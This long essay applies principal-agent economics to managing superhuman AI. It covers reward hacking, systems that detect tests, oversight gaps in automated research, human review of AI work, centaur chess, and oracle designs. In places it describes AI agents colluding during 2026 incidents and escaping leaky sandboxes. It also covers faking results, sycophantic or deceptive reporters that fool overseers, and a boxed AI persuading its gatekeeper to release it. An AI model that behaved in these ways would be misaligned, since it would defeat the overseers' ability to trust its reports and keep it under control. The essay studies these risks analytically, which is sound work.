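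Someone who knows less than the agents they manage can benefit from rivalry between them, because each agent has something to gain by exposing the others' faults. A patient, for example, can get a second opinion from another surgeon who would like the work. Owners of AI systems could similarly reward them for finding one another's mistakes. But many of the agents in the July attack helped one another instead. Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same things, so agreement among ten copies may be little better evidence than the judgement of one.

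A professional's reputation is valuable because the same person has to live with it for decades. A new AI model replaces the old one within months, and a good record at one level of ability is weak evidence about the next. However, AI developers run 100,000 tests on a model, far more trials than any employer could give a job applicant. These tests help find honest mistakes, but they are much less informative about a system that can tell when it is being tested. Hinton calls this the "Volkswagen effect", ABC Color reports, after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and cut their emissions during them.

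Rewarding visible results is the management method that carries over best to a superhuman AI. Somebody who knows nothing about engineering can see that a bridge is standing, and principals have long used results to motivate agents whose work they could not watch. Suppose a project succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works hard and 30% of the time if it does not, and the hard work costs the agent the equivalent of $10,000. The principal can see only whether the project succeeds, so they promise a bonus for success and nothing for failure. With a bonus of $20,000, hard work is worth 0.8 × $20,000 − $10,000 = $6,000 to the agent, and idleness is worth 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000, so any larger bonus makes hard work the better choice. At $20,000, the principal pays $16,000 on average for work that cost the agent $10,000. Economists call the extra $6,000 an agency rent.

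The arrangement works even if the principal understands nothing about the job, but it relies on the principal having thought of everything the agent might do. If the agent can fake a success for $1,000, and the fake passes inspection 95% of the time, faking earns the agent an average of 0.95 × $20,000 − $1,000 = $18,000. The agent will fake the result, and a larger bonus makes faking more attractive. AI developers call this reward hacking.

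Managing people also relies heavily on shared values, most of which employees already have when they are hired. A new accountant, for example, almost certainly opposes mass murder without being taught to by the employer. AI developers have to instill such values through training. Hinton wants systems to care about people so deeply that they would not remove that concern even if they could rewrite their own code, much as a tired mother might wish for sleep without wishing to lose the instinct that wakes her. LeCun's idea of AI systems as staff with no wish to take over would depend on similar values. Neither has shown how to train such a disposition reliably or how to confirm that a system has it.

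Principals can monitor AI agents more closely than human staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that continuous monitoring is neither practical nor socially acceptable for people but is feasible for AI agents, which also leave extensive logs of their work. An employer who could read most of a lawyer's working notes could rely less on the lawyer's reputation. How much this helps depends on whether the notes are honest and whether anyone reads them.

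### Does economic theory predict disaster?

Economists have studied principals and agents since the 1970s. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that their work does not support fears about AI. He wrote that people often hire agents who are smarter than they are, and that the literature does not find agency problems becoming catastrophic as agents get smarter. The bonus example fits his view, because the principal loses $6,000 to the agent but is still better off for hiring it, provided success is worth enough.

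Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020) that the literature offers little evidence either way. In most of the models, the agent knows something the principal doesn't, such as how hard it worked, but isn't better at thinking. The models also tend to assume that someone will enforce the contract. Agency rents measure what the agent gains from its position, which may be far less than the principal loses. For example, a burglar who breaks a $5,000 window to steal a $50 radio gains $50, while the owner loses $5,050.

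Their reading seems more accurate than Hanson's. A lack of disasters in a set of models is weak evidence if the models leave out the conditions that people are worried about, such as unawareness. But pessimists can't use the theory to show that the heir must lose his company either, and Hanson is right that ordinary experience with clever agents is mostly good, though those agents have all been human.

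### Control as ordinary work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to manage AI much as they manage other powerful machines. *AI as Normal Technology* compares the change to industrialisation, when machines took over physical tasks and people's work increasingly consisted of operating and supervising them. It predicts that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them. It also argues that people can control AI without making it perfectly well-disposed or approving every output. Engineers can, for example, give a program only the access it needs for its task and design equipment to fail safely. Companies have a commercial reason to use these methods, since a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

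LeCun takes a similar view of the 2026 attacks. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the incidents "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the isolated environments meant to hold them were leaky and badly designed. But ordinary management also includes deciding whether to stop a test, and after the alarm in June, OpenAI's staff let theirs run on even though they had the information and the right to stop it.

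Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out what such work requires. A person can intervene usefully only if they understand enough to recognise when something is wrong and have enough control to change it. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can correct a single report, a senior colleague can audit many reports, and a safety officer can watch for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy. Poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. (People who do have the means can still use them badly and override a system that was right.)

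Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. His *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that people could not manage systems far more capable than themselves in the ordinary way, and that such systems would absorb power from their builders instead of granting it to them. He compares the situation to that of a chief executive who lives much more slowly than the company. If the staff worked 50 times faster than their boss, the boss would return from a week's holiday to find that almost a year of work had gone by. The boss could still give orders, but they would be based on outdated knowledge of the company. Even if no one rebelled, the boss could lose real authority, because the staff would have to summarise everything, decide what was worth mentioning, and guess what the boss would have wanted in the meantime.

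The comparison is most convincing about the speed and volume of work, which people can already observe. It is less convincing as a claim that people must lose control, because a boss can order the staff to stop and wait. Whether the staff would obey depends on their motives, and whether the boss would give the order depends on what competitors are doing. In a lecture to machine learning researchers, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that his and Kapoor's framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that this process was starting to happen across the industry. For both sides, therefore, AI research is the work where human control matters most.

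### How much of AI research people still direct

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development and at least collaborates on more than 90% of it. Anthropic put the share that Claude led in February at under 1%. The 26% figure is approximate because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding it.

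In Aghion and Tirole's terms, approval is formal authority, and the figures do not measure how often the person approving is informed. There are signs that approvers are informed less often than they used to be. An Anthropic employee quoted by Bodkin and colleagues described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff now have no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another has produced, and thought people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. These are remarks by a few people, and researchers who feel in control of their work have less reason to post about it.

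This can happen even when the work isn't too difficult for people. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm oversight long before its content is beyond experts. A reviewer who can study 20 changes a day properly can keep up if agents submit 20, but can study only 5% of them if agents submit 400, even if every change is simple. This is the situation in the bottom row of the table, and agents don't have to be superhuman to cause it. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that code output had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Better code might partly explain the drop, but the rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts.

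People may also lose the ability to check an agent's work. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran randomised experiments in 2026 with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not significantly faster on average. This may not apply to experts who already know a system well, but it would apply to the people who replace them.

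Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time for review, providing better monitoring tools, or making fewer errors than people do. It could widen the gap by producing more work to review, raising the stakes of each decision, or leaving companies with fewer researchers who know the code firsthand. To measure which is happening, they propose that companies record how researchers spend their time, which important decisions they leave to AI, what each system has permission to do, and how often a system tries to subvert the research. When companies find a fault, they could also trace what kind of review failed to catch it.

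Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures arrive late and that a company cannot tell from them when to stop. They propose an oral examination in which independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together, the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and must be familiar with the findings. If they fail, work on that research and any release that depends on it must stop until they pass. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases.

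Sampling suits this purpose quite well. If a team does not understand 30% of its work, ten random audits have about a 97% chance of finding at least one example, and people may read more carefully if they know they could be audited. If a system had hidden a single flaw in one of 1,000 pieces of work, however, ten audits would miss it 99% of the time. The examination also does not require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because researchers generally cannot. Regulators already test the knowledge of people who run nuclear reactors, but those tests cover machines that somebody understands.

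## Whether human advice still improves a superhuman system

People who direct an AI system may also try to improve its work by correcting or advising it. They could contribute better judgement about the task, information the system lacks, or a statement of what they want. Suppose a couple ask a superhuman program to design their house. The program is far better than they are at designing beams and drains, so they would be foolish to change the thickness of a beam. But they may know that the lane floods every spring, which no map shows, and only they can decide whether they want a bigger kitchen or a bigger garden.

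Superior skill by itself removes only the value of their judgement. The best architect in the world could still be unaware of the flooding. (A very skilled one might work it out from the slope of the land, so the line between skill and information is not perfectly sharp.)

Human judgement can also remain useful for a while after a system overtakes people, because a system that is better on average may still make mistakes that a person would catch. Letting people correct those mistakes improves the results only if they don't change too many right answers to wrong ones.

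### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases, and a reviewer who can overrule it corrects 60% of its errors but reverses 10% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 30 of the system's 50 errors and reverses 95 of its 950 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%.

In general, if the system is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors and reverses a fraction *w* of its right answers, the final accuracy is

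*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The reviewer helps only if *w* is less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, which is about 3.2% in this example. This means the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, but this reviewer is only six times as likely. The table shows how the same reviewer affects better and worse systems.

| System alone | With the reviewer | Wrong reversals must stay below |
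|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 25.7% |
| 90% | 87% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 88.5% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 89.7% | 0.6% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a better system leaves fewer errors to find and more right answers that the reviewer could mistakenly change to wrong ones. In practice the reviewer would probably also find a smaller share of the errors, since a very good system's remaining errors are likely to be hard to spot.

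A reviewer can improve accuracy by intervening less. One who corrected only 20% of the system's errors but reversed just 0.5% of its right answers would raise accuracy from 95% to about 95.5%. To do that, the reviewer would need to tell when their doubts about an answer were reliable.

Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. The first reviewer overturns 95 right answers and corrects 30 wrong ones, but is still worth having if a missed error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a needless reversal. That may well be the case when a reviewer can stop a dangerous plan but also delays a few harmless ones.

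### Chess players with engines

Chess has the longest record of people trying to improve a superhuman program's decisions. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov recalls that after losing to Deep Blue in 1997, he wondered what would happen if people and machines played as partners (Kasparov, 2010). He tried it the next year in Spain, drawing 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a chess engine.

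From 2005, online "freestyle" chess tournaments let players use any help they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first of a well-known series with three ordinary computers and four engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his colleague, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher than they were. Without engines, the amateurs could have expected to score about one point in every 300 games against such players.

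De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) concluded that a weak human using a machine with a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong human using a machine with a worse process. A single tournament is weak evidence for a general rule. If the rule is right, the amateurs' advantage came from knowing how to use their engines, since they were not especially good at chess.

Engines were soon competitive without human help. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in a qualifying stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that it finished sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time, won with his wife Iweta, an International Master.

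By 2014 the human advantage was small. Arno Nickel directed a tournament that year in which entrants could play as human-engine teams, known as centaurs, or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, the centaurs led 53.5 to 42.5 in games against engines playing alone, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. By the Elo formula this lead corresponds to about 40 rating points, and with only 37 decisive games it could be partly luck. The centaurs also had the white pieces, which carry a slight advantage, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White.

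People helped by choosing openings, deciding how long to spend on a move and comparing engines that disagreed. They also lost points because they made mistakes operating the programs and took time to handle them. One player missed a winning queen move because several engines scored it as no better than a draw. His opponent noticed its strength when another engine, Komodo, began to analyse it. Most of these contributions involve managing engines, which software can also learn to do. In a large freestyle chess event in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third.

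*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) used simulated chess teams to study what a weaker partner could still add. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, with a version of the chess engine Leela. When the two preferred different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40% against a fixed opponent and Leela alone scored 35%. Their team scored up to 50% with a strong chess engine as manager, and 54% with a manager that had learned from game results which partner to trust in which positions.

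When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither kind of manager could make the team better than Leela alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein also tried an idealised manager that could play out both suggested moves against the opponent before choosing one. With this manager, the team did better than Leela alone even at the largest gap in skill. Maia therefore sometimes suggested the better move, but the realistic managers couldn't identify those moves reliably enough to improve on Leela. Some of the moves may have been better only against that particular opponent, since the idealised manager tested them against its replies.

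### A championship with no ordinary wins

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. People could once improve considerably on the engines' moves. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, describes a game in which the engines of the time recommended castling because it kept White a pawn ahead, although the resulting endgame was a certain draw. Edwards instead played a rook move whose value lay too far ahead for the engines to calculate. It led to a different endgame, which he won.

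Engines based on neural networks have made such wins very rare. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) reports that Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and that one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

The 33rd final began in November 2022 and ended in August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, explains that the other ten were wins only because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, had died. The ten players who won these games shared the title. The next final started in December 2024 with 15 players because the federation could not find 17 qualified people willing to enter.

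The draws show that no finalist could add enough to an engine to beat another finalist, but they don't show that the finalists added nothing. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play perfectly, although nobody has proved it. If two teams both play well enough to hold the draw, their results can't show which team is better. In the same way, two adults who know noughts and crosses will draw every game, however different their abilities.

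The final also had no engines playing alone, so there is nothing to compare the human players with. An engine alone might have drawn all its games, or lost one that a person would have saved. A better test would match engines with human partners against the same engines without them, starting from positions unbalanced enough for one side to win. Research and business have no obvious equivalent of a forced draw, so a small improvement in judgement, from a person or a machine, could still matter there.

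### Experiments with human-AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many other tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations of individual scores.

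Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both partners when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, as the reviewer does in the arithmetic above.

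One of the studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, found both outcomes using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. At identifying fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have reversed more than 5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

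In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone's explanation is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the pooled experiments do not test it directly.

Their results also varied a great deal. Combinations showed a loss on tasks where people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and a small gain, which could be due to chance, on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and that the experiments predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss might therefore have been disappearing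 as systems and experiments improved.

More recent evidence suggests that this loss has not disappeared. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), by the same researchers, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments, so it is not evidence that the loss has grown since 2024.

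AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and warn that the agents may have missed or misread some studies. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models studied are probably well behind the best now available.

In one medical trial, doctors using GPT-4, now an old model, scored lower than GPT-4 did alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4 as well as the usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first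 impression, but the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

Results since 2024 fit the idea that people can improve an AI's work only where it still makes mistakes or needs help. In Mercor's accounting trial, Claude Opus 5 made no mistakes, so a junior accountant who changed its answers could only have lowered its score. OpenAI's research agents could not finish most of the longer tasks without help, so people could still improve their results.

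Practice with feedback may help people work better with an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that teams tended to do better when people learned afterwards whether each answer was right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. Most experiments gave no such feedback, so they may understate what an experienced reviewer could do. The finding is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways. Feedback is also available only for work whose results people can check.

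### Information and purposes

These experiments mostly measure judgement. In Cabrera's study, people and the AI judged the same reviews and pictures, and the researchers had already decided which answers were right. In chess, both partners see the whole board and the rules fix the goal. So the losses are weak evidence about people who have information the system lacks or who choose its goal.

Suppose a hospital's system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A nurse overrules it in 20 cases, each time because a patient has told her something that is missing from the records. If she is right in 15 of them and the system was right in the other five, accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, even if she is much worse than the system at medicine. Accuracy would probably rise further if she told the system what she had heard and let it reconsider, because it is more skilled and can make better use of the same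 fact.

The information has to be new to the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may agree simply because both come from the same literature and datasets. A chemist who has read the same papers as the system adds little, but one who saw an assistant drop the sample can add a lot. People will have less of this kind of information to contribute as companies give systems access to more records, cameras and messages, even if the systems become no more skilled. People may also fail to pass on what they know. The couple might never mention the flooded lane if they did not realise it affected the design, though a good system would ask.

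Of all the ways people can help a superhuman system, saying what they want depends least on how their skill compares with the system's. A system that had studied the couple's habits might predict their choice between the kitchen and the garden better than they could themselves. But if they had not yet made up their minds, there would be no settled preference for it to discover. They still need to understand their options. If each plan would change their lives in ways they could not follow, they could give the system only general wishes and would have to let it fill in the rest. The system would then have most of the real authority, even though the couple kept the formal right to decide.

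## Asking a superhuman system for advice

People who can no longer improve a superhuman system's work may still want to use what it knows without letting it act. An oracle is an AI system for that purpose. It only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. In the strictest designs, it exchanges only text with its users and has no robot arms, internet connection or control over other machines.

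### The case for an oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, thought that an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, might be safer than one free to act, though still dangerous. Its main attraction is that a person still makes the decision. A hospital that asks an oracle how to treat a patient can compare the answer with its doctors' opinions, order another test or ignore the advice. A system that gave the treatment itself would leave no time to do any of this.

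A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, adds that a safe oracle should be easier to build than a safe autonomous system. An autonomous system would need to share most of its builders' values, and communists, libertarians and religious groups disagree about what those should be. They would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately.

An oracle needs to know something about human values to give answers that are useful as well as accurate, though it probably needs to know much less than a system that acts for people without asking. A patient who asks about a drug's side effects could get thousands of true statements in reply. A list of them all would be useless, and to choose among them the oracle would need some idea of what the patient cares about.

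### Questions that leave something out

Suppose a town asks an oracle for the cheapest way to stop the river flooding its high street, and the oracle proposes a channel that would send the water into the next village. The answer is correct, because the town asked only about the high street and the cost. The townspeople would probably notice the problem, since they know where the village is. They would be much less likely to notice if the channel slowly contaminated an unmapped underground water source.

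The townspeople could also ask the oracle what they would dislike about the plan if they fully understood it. This would help a great deal if the oracle were honest. But it would have to predict their objections correctly and report them, so the town would be relying on it for more than facts about rivers.

An answer can also be true and relevant but too difficult for the people who asked. Sometimes the only difficulty is length. A person who needs a minute to follow each step of the reasoning behind an answer could get through 10,000 steps in about four working weeks. A million steps would take about eight years, though a team might share the work.

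Extra time helps less when people lack the necessary ideas, like the medieval householder with a drawing of an air conditioner. The oracle could teach them the physics, or it could give them a short explanation and choose which parts to leave out. The householder could still build the machine and see whether the room got cooler, but not every plan is safe to test this way.

### Answers that people approve of

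Developers who reward a system for answers that people like may train it to tell users what they want to hear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces this habit, called sycophancy, to training AI models to please. LawZero is a nonprofit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People approve the plan if the forecast footage shows the diamond still in place.

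A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. To forecast the footage accurately, the predictor might have to work out that this would happen. It would then contain information about the theft, but people would see only footage of a diamond.

The developers could train another part of the system, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they believed they knew the answer. Suppose they label 990 of 1,000 such cases correctly, but tampering fools them in the other ten. A reporter that gives the true answer would match 990 labels, while one that gives the answer a person watching the footage would believe would match all 1,000, so training would favour the second.

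If the developers removed the ten bad cases, the two reporters would score equally, so the data would not determine which of them training produced. The reporters would give different answers only when something had fooled the people watching, which is when the developers most need a truthful reporter.

A truthful reporter might be easier to learn than one that gives the answer a human observer would believe, because it only has to extract what the predictor has already computed and doesn't have to model the observer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu did not think developers could count on this. If the predictor represents the world very differently from the way people do, translating its internal state into human terms could be harder than modelling what a person would believe.

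This can happen as long as the vault system can forecast tampering that people would miss, even if it has no hostile goal and is not superhuman in general.

### An adviser with aims of its own

Even an oracle whose only goal is to be right could have a reason to influence events. If its designers reward it for predictions that come true, it may phrase a prediction in a way that helps bring about the predicted event. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people usually want a warning to prove false, because they hope to prevent what it describes.

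People disagree about whether an oracle must have goals. A wiki page on *Oracle AI* describes the argument that an oracle has to select a few correct beliefs from a great many wrong ones, which is a goal-directed process. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* defines a goal more narrowly, as a preference between outcomes. A program that learns to sort pictures into cats and dogs by matching its observations has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers counted mistakes about cats double. LawZero's definition is more useful here because the danger comes from an oracle that prefers some states of the world to others, and finding correct beliefs does not by itself require such a preference.

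An oracle with such preferences could pursue them by persuading its users. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played its gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for keeping it confined. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts. These were informal games with very small stakes, so they are weak evidence about what would happen in a guarded laboratory, but Yudkowsky had only human abilities.

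Economists have a more exact account of advice from an interested expert. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel considered an expert who knows a number *m*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener does not know *m*. They hear the expert's message, which they cannot check, and choose an action *y*. The two parties' losses are

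Listener: (*y* − *m*)²

Expert: (*y* − *m* − *b*)²

The listener therefore wants *y* to equal *m*, while the expert wants it to be higher by the bias *b*.

Suppose the right amount for a council to spend on flood defences could be anything from nothing to $100 million. An oracle knows the right amount, but its goals favour spending $5 million more, so *b* is 1/20. If the council believed the oracle's exact figures, the oracle would add $5 million to each. A council that expected this would subtract $5 million, so the oracle would add $10 million instead, and so on, until exact figures conveyed nothing.

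Vaguer advice can still be believable. In the most informative equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, the expert reveals only which of *N* ranges contains *m*. *N* is the largest whole number for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so there are three. The cuts between them are at 2/15 and 7/15, or about $13.3 million and $46.7 million. The council responds to each message by spending the midpoint of that range, about $6.7 million, $30 million or $73.3 million.

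The oracle has no reason to lie about the range. When the right amount is exactly $13.3 million, the oracle wants the council to spend $18.3 million. That is halfway between the $6.7 million the council would spend after the lower message and the $30 million it would spend after the higher one, so the oracle is indifferent between the two messages. The oracle prefers the lower message for any smaller amount and the higher message for a slightly larger one. Each range is $20 million wider than the one below it, so the advice is vaguest when the council needs to spend the most.

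If *b* is 1/4 or more, even two ranges fail the condition, and the oracle's messages carry no information. Making the oracle more capable does not help, because the expert in the model already knows *m* exactly.

The model overstates people's abilities. Its listener is fully rational, knows the size and direction of the expert's bias, and works out exactly what each message implies. A real council would not know an oracle's bias or exactly what its messages implied, and the oracle might be more persuasive than any professional. In other ways the model is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the council cannot check anything and that the oracle has no reputation to protect. But it does show a weakness in Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, since an oracle that did not want people to control it would have a very large bias on that question.

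### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, looked for designs that would be safe under very pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. One of their designs is the counterfactual oracle.

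1. People ask a question that an automatic system can score later, such as what profit a company will make next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random device decides whether to hide it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this hiding an erasure, and it happens only occasionally.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

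The oracle gains no reward by manipulating its readers, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time they see its answer. It gets the best average reward by always giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. If *F* is the quantity being predicted and *E* is the event that the answer is erased, that answer is the expected value of *F* given *E*. This requires a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they really expect.

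Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without a published forecast, plus 60% of the forecast itself. Suppose a company would have made 6 without a published forecast. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and once people read this, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. If the designers had rewarded the oracle for accurate forecasts that people read, it could have forecast 10.5. The company would then have made 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, and the forecast would have been right because it had raised the profit.

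The counterfactual answer is therefore wrong about the world in which people read it, and the network's error in those cases never fell to zero. This hardly matters for warnings. If the oracle forecasts that a dam will fail in a world where nobody reads the forecast, people can read it and repair the dam.

The scheme is less suitable for advice about what to do. If people ask whether a new treatment works, they must be willing to run the trial whenever an erasure occurs, or there will be no result to score. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. That condition would be hard to meet if many companies were asking similar oracles about the same markets. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the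 system uses for planning, so people never have to discard a real answer.

The most serious problem with the argument is its assumption that the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose, and only for the current question. An oracle that had learned a different goal in training could use the answers people read to pursue that goal without losing any reward. So even a counterfactual design that works removes one reason to manipulate people, but the oracle may have others.

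### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed limiting what an oracle can say. People write a list of answers they are confident are harmless, and the oracle picks one. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". If the list names companies, people might ask which company's shares will do best over the next week. The oracle's reward would then fall evenly from 1 for picking the best company to 0 for the worst.

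The design can handle some questions whose answers are hard to score. A funder who wants to know which research project is most promising can pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The oracle's reward then depends on how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

People read these answers, so self-fulfilling predictions are a problem again. For example, investors may buy a share because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer does not change when an answer is announced.

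Answers that are each harmless can also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but five bits allow only 32 answers and they need to choose among 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Unless they can score the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both released. A single oracle could do the same over several questions if it cared about later rewards. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify any one of about a million messages.

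Even a short answer can do harm. A false "yes" could be disastrous if the question was whether a reactor is safe to restart. In the flood-defence example, the council would lose no information if the oracle were limited to three messages, because only three are informative at that level of bias, but the limit would not make the oracle less biased.

The list also removes much of the reason for asking a superhuman adviser. People have to write the answers beforehand, so the oracle can only rank options they have already thought of. A medieval householder's list might have included river water and thicker walls, but could not have included an air conditioner.

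### Tools that turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that developers could build powerful AI as a tool. He thought a much more capable system could work like a map program, which works out several routes and displays them for the driver to choose from. The system would calculate and report its results without trying to bring about any particular outcome.

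The essayist Gwern Branwen objected in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such systems would be under pressure to become agents. One reason is commercial. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each trade that a program recommends, a rival whose program trades by itself can make thousands of trades in that time. The other reason is that acting can make a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on should learn faster than one that waits for people to choose.

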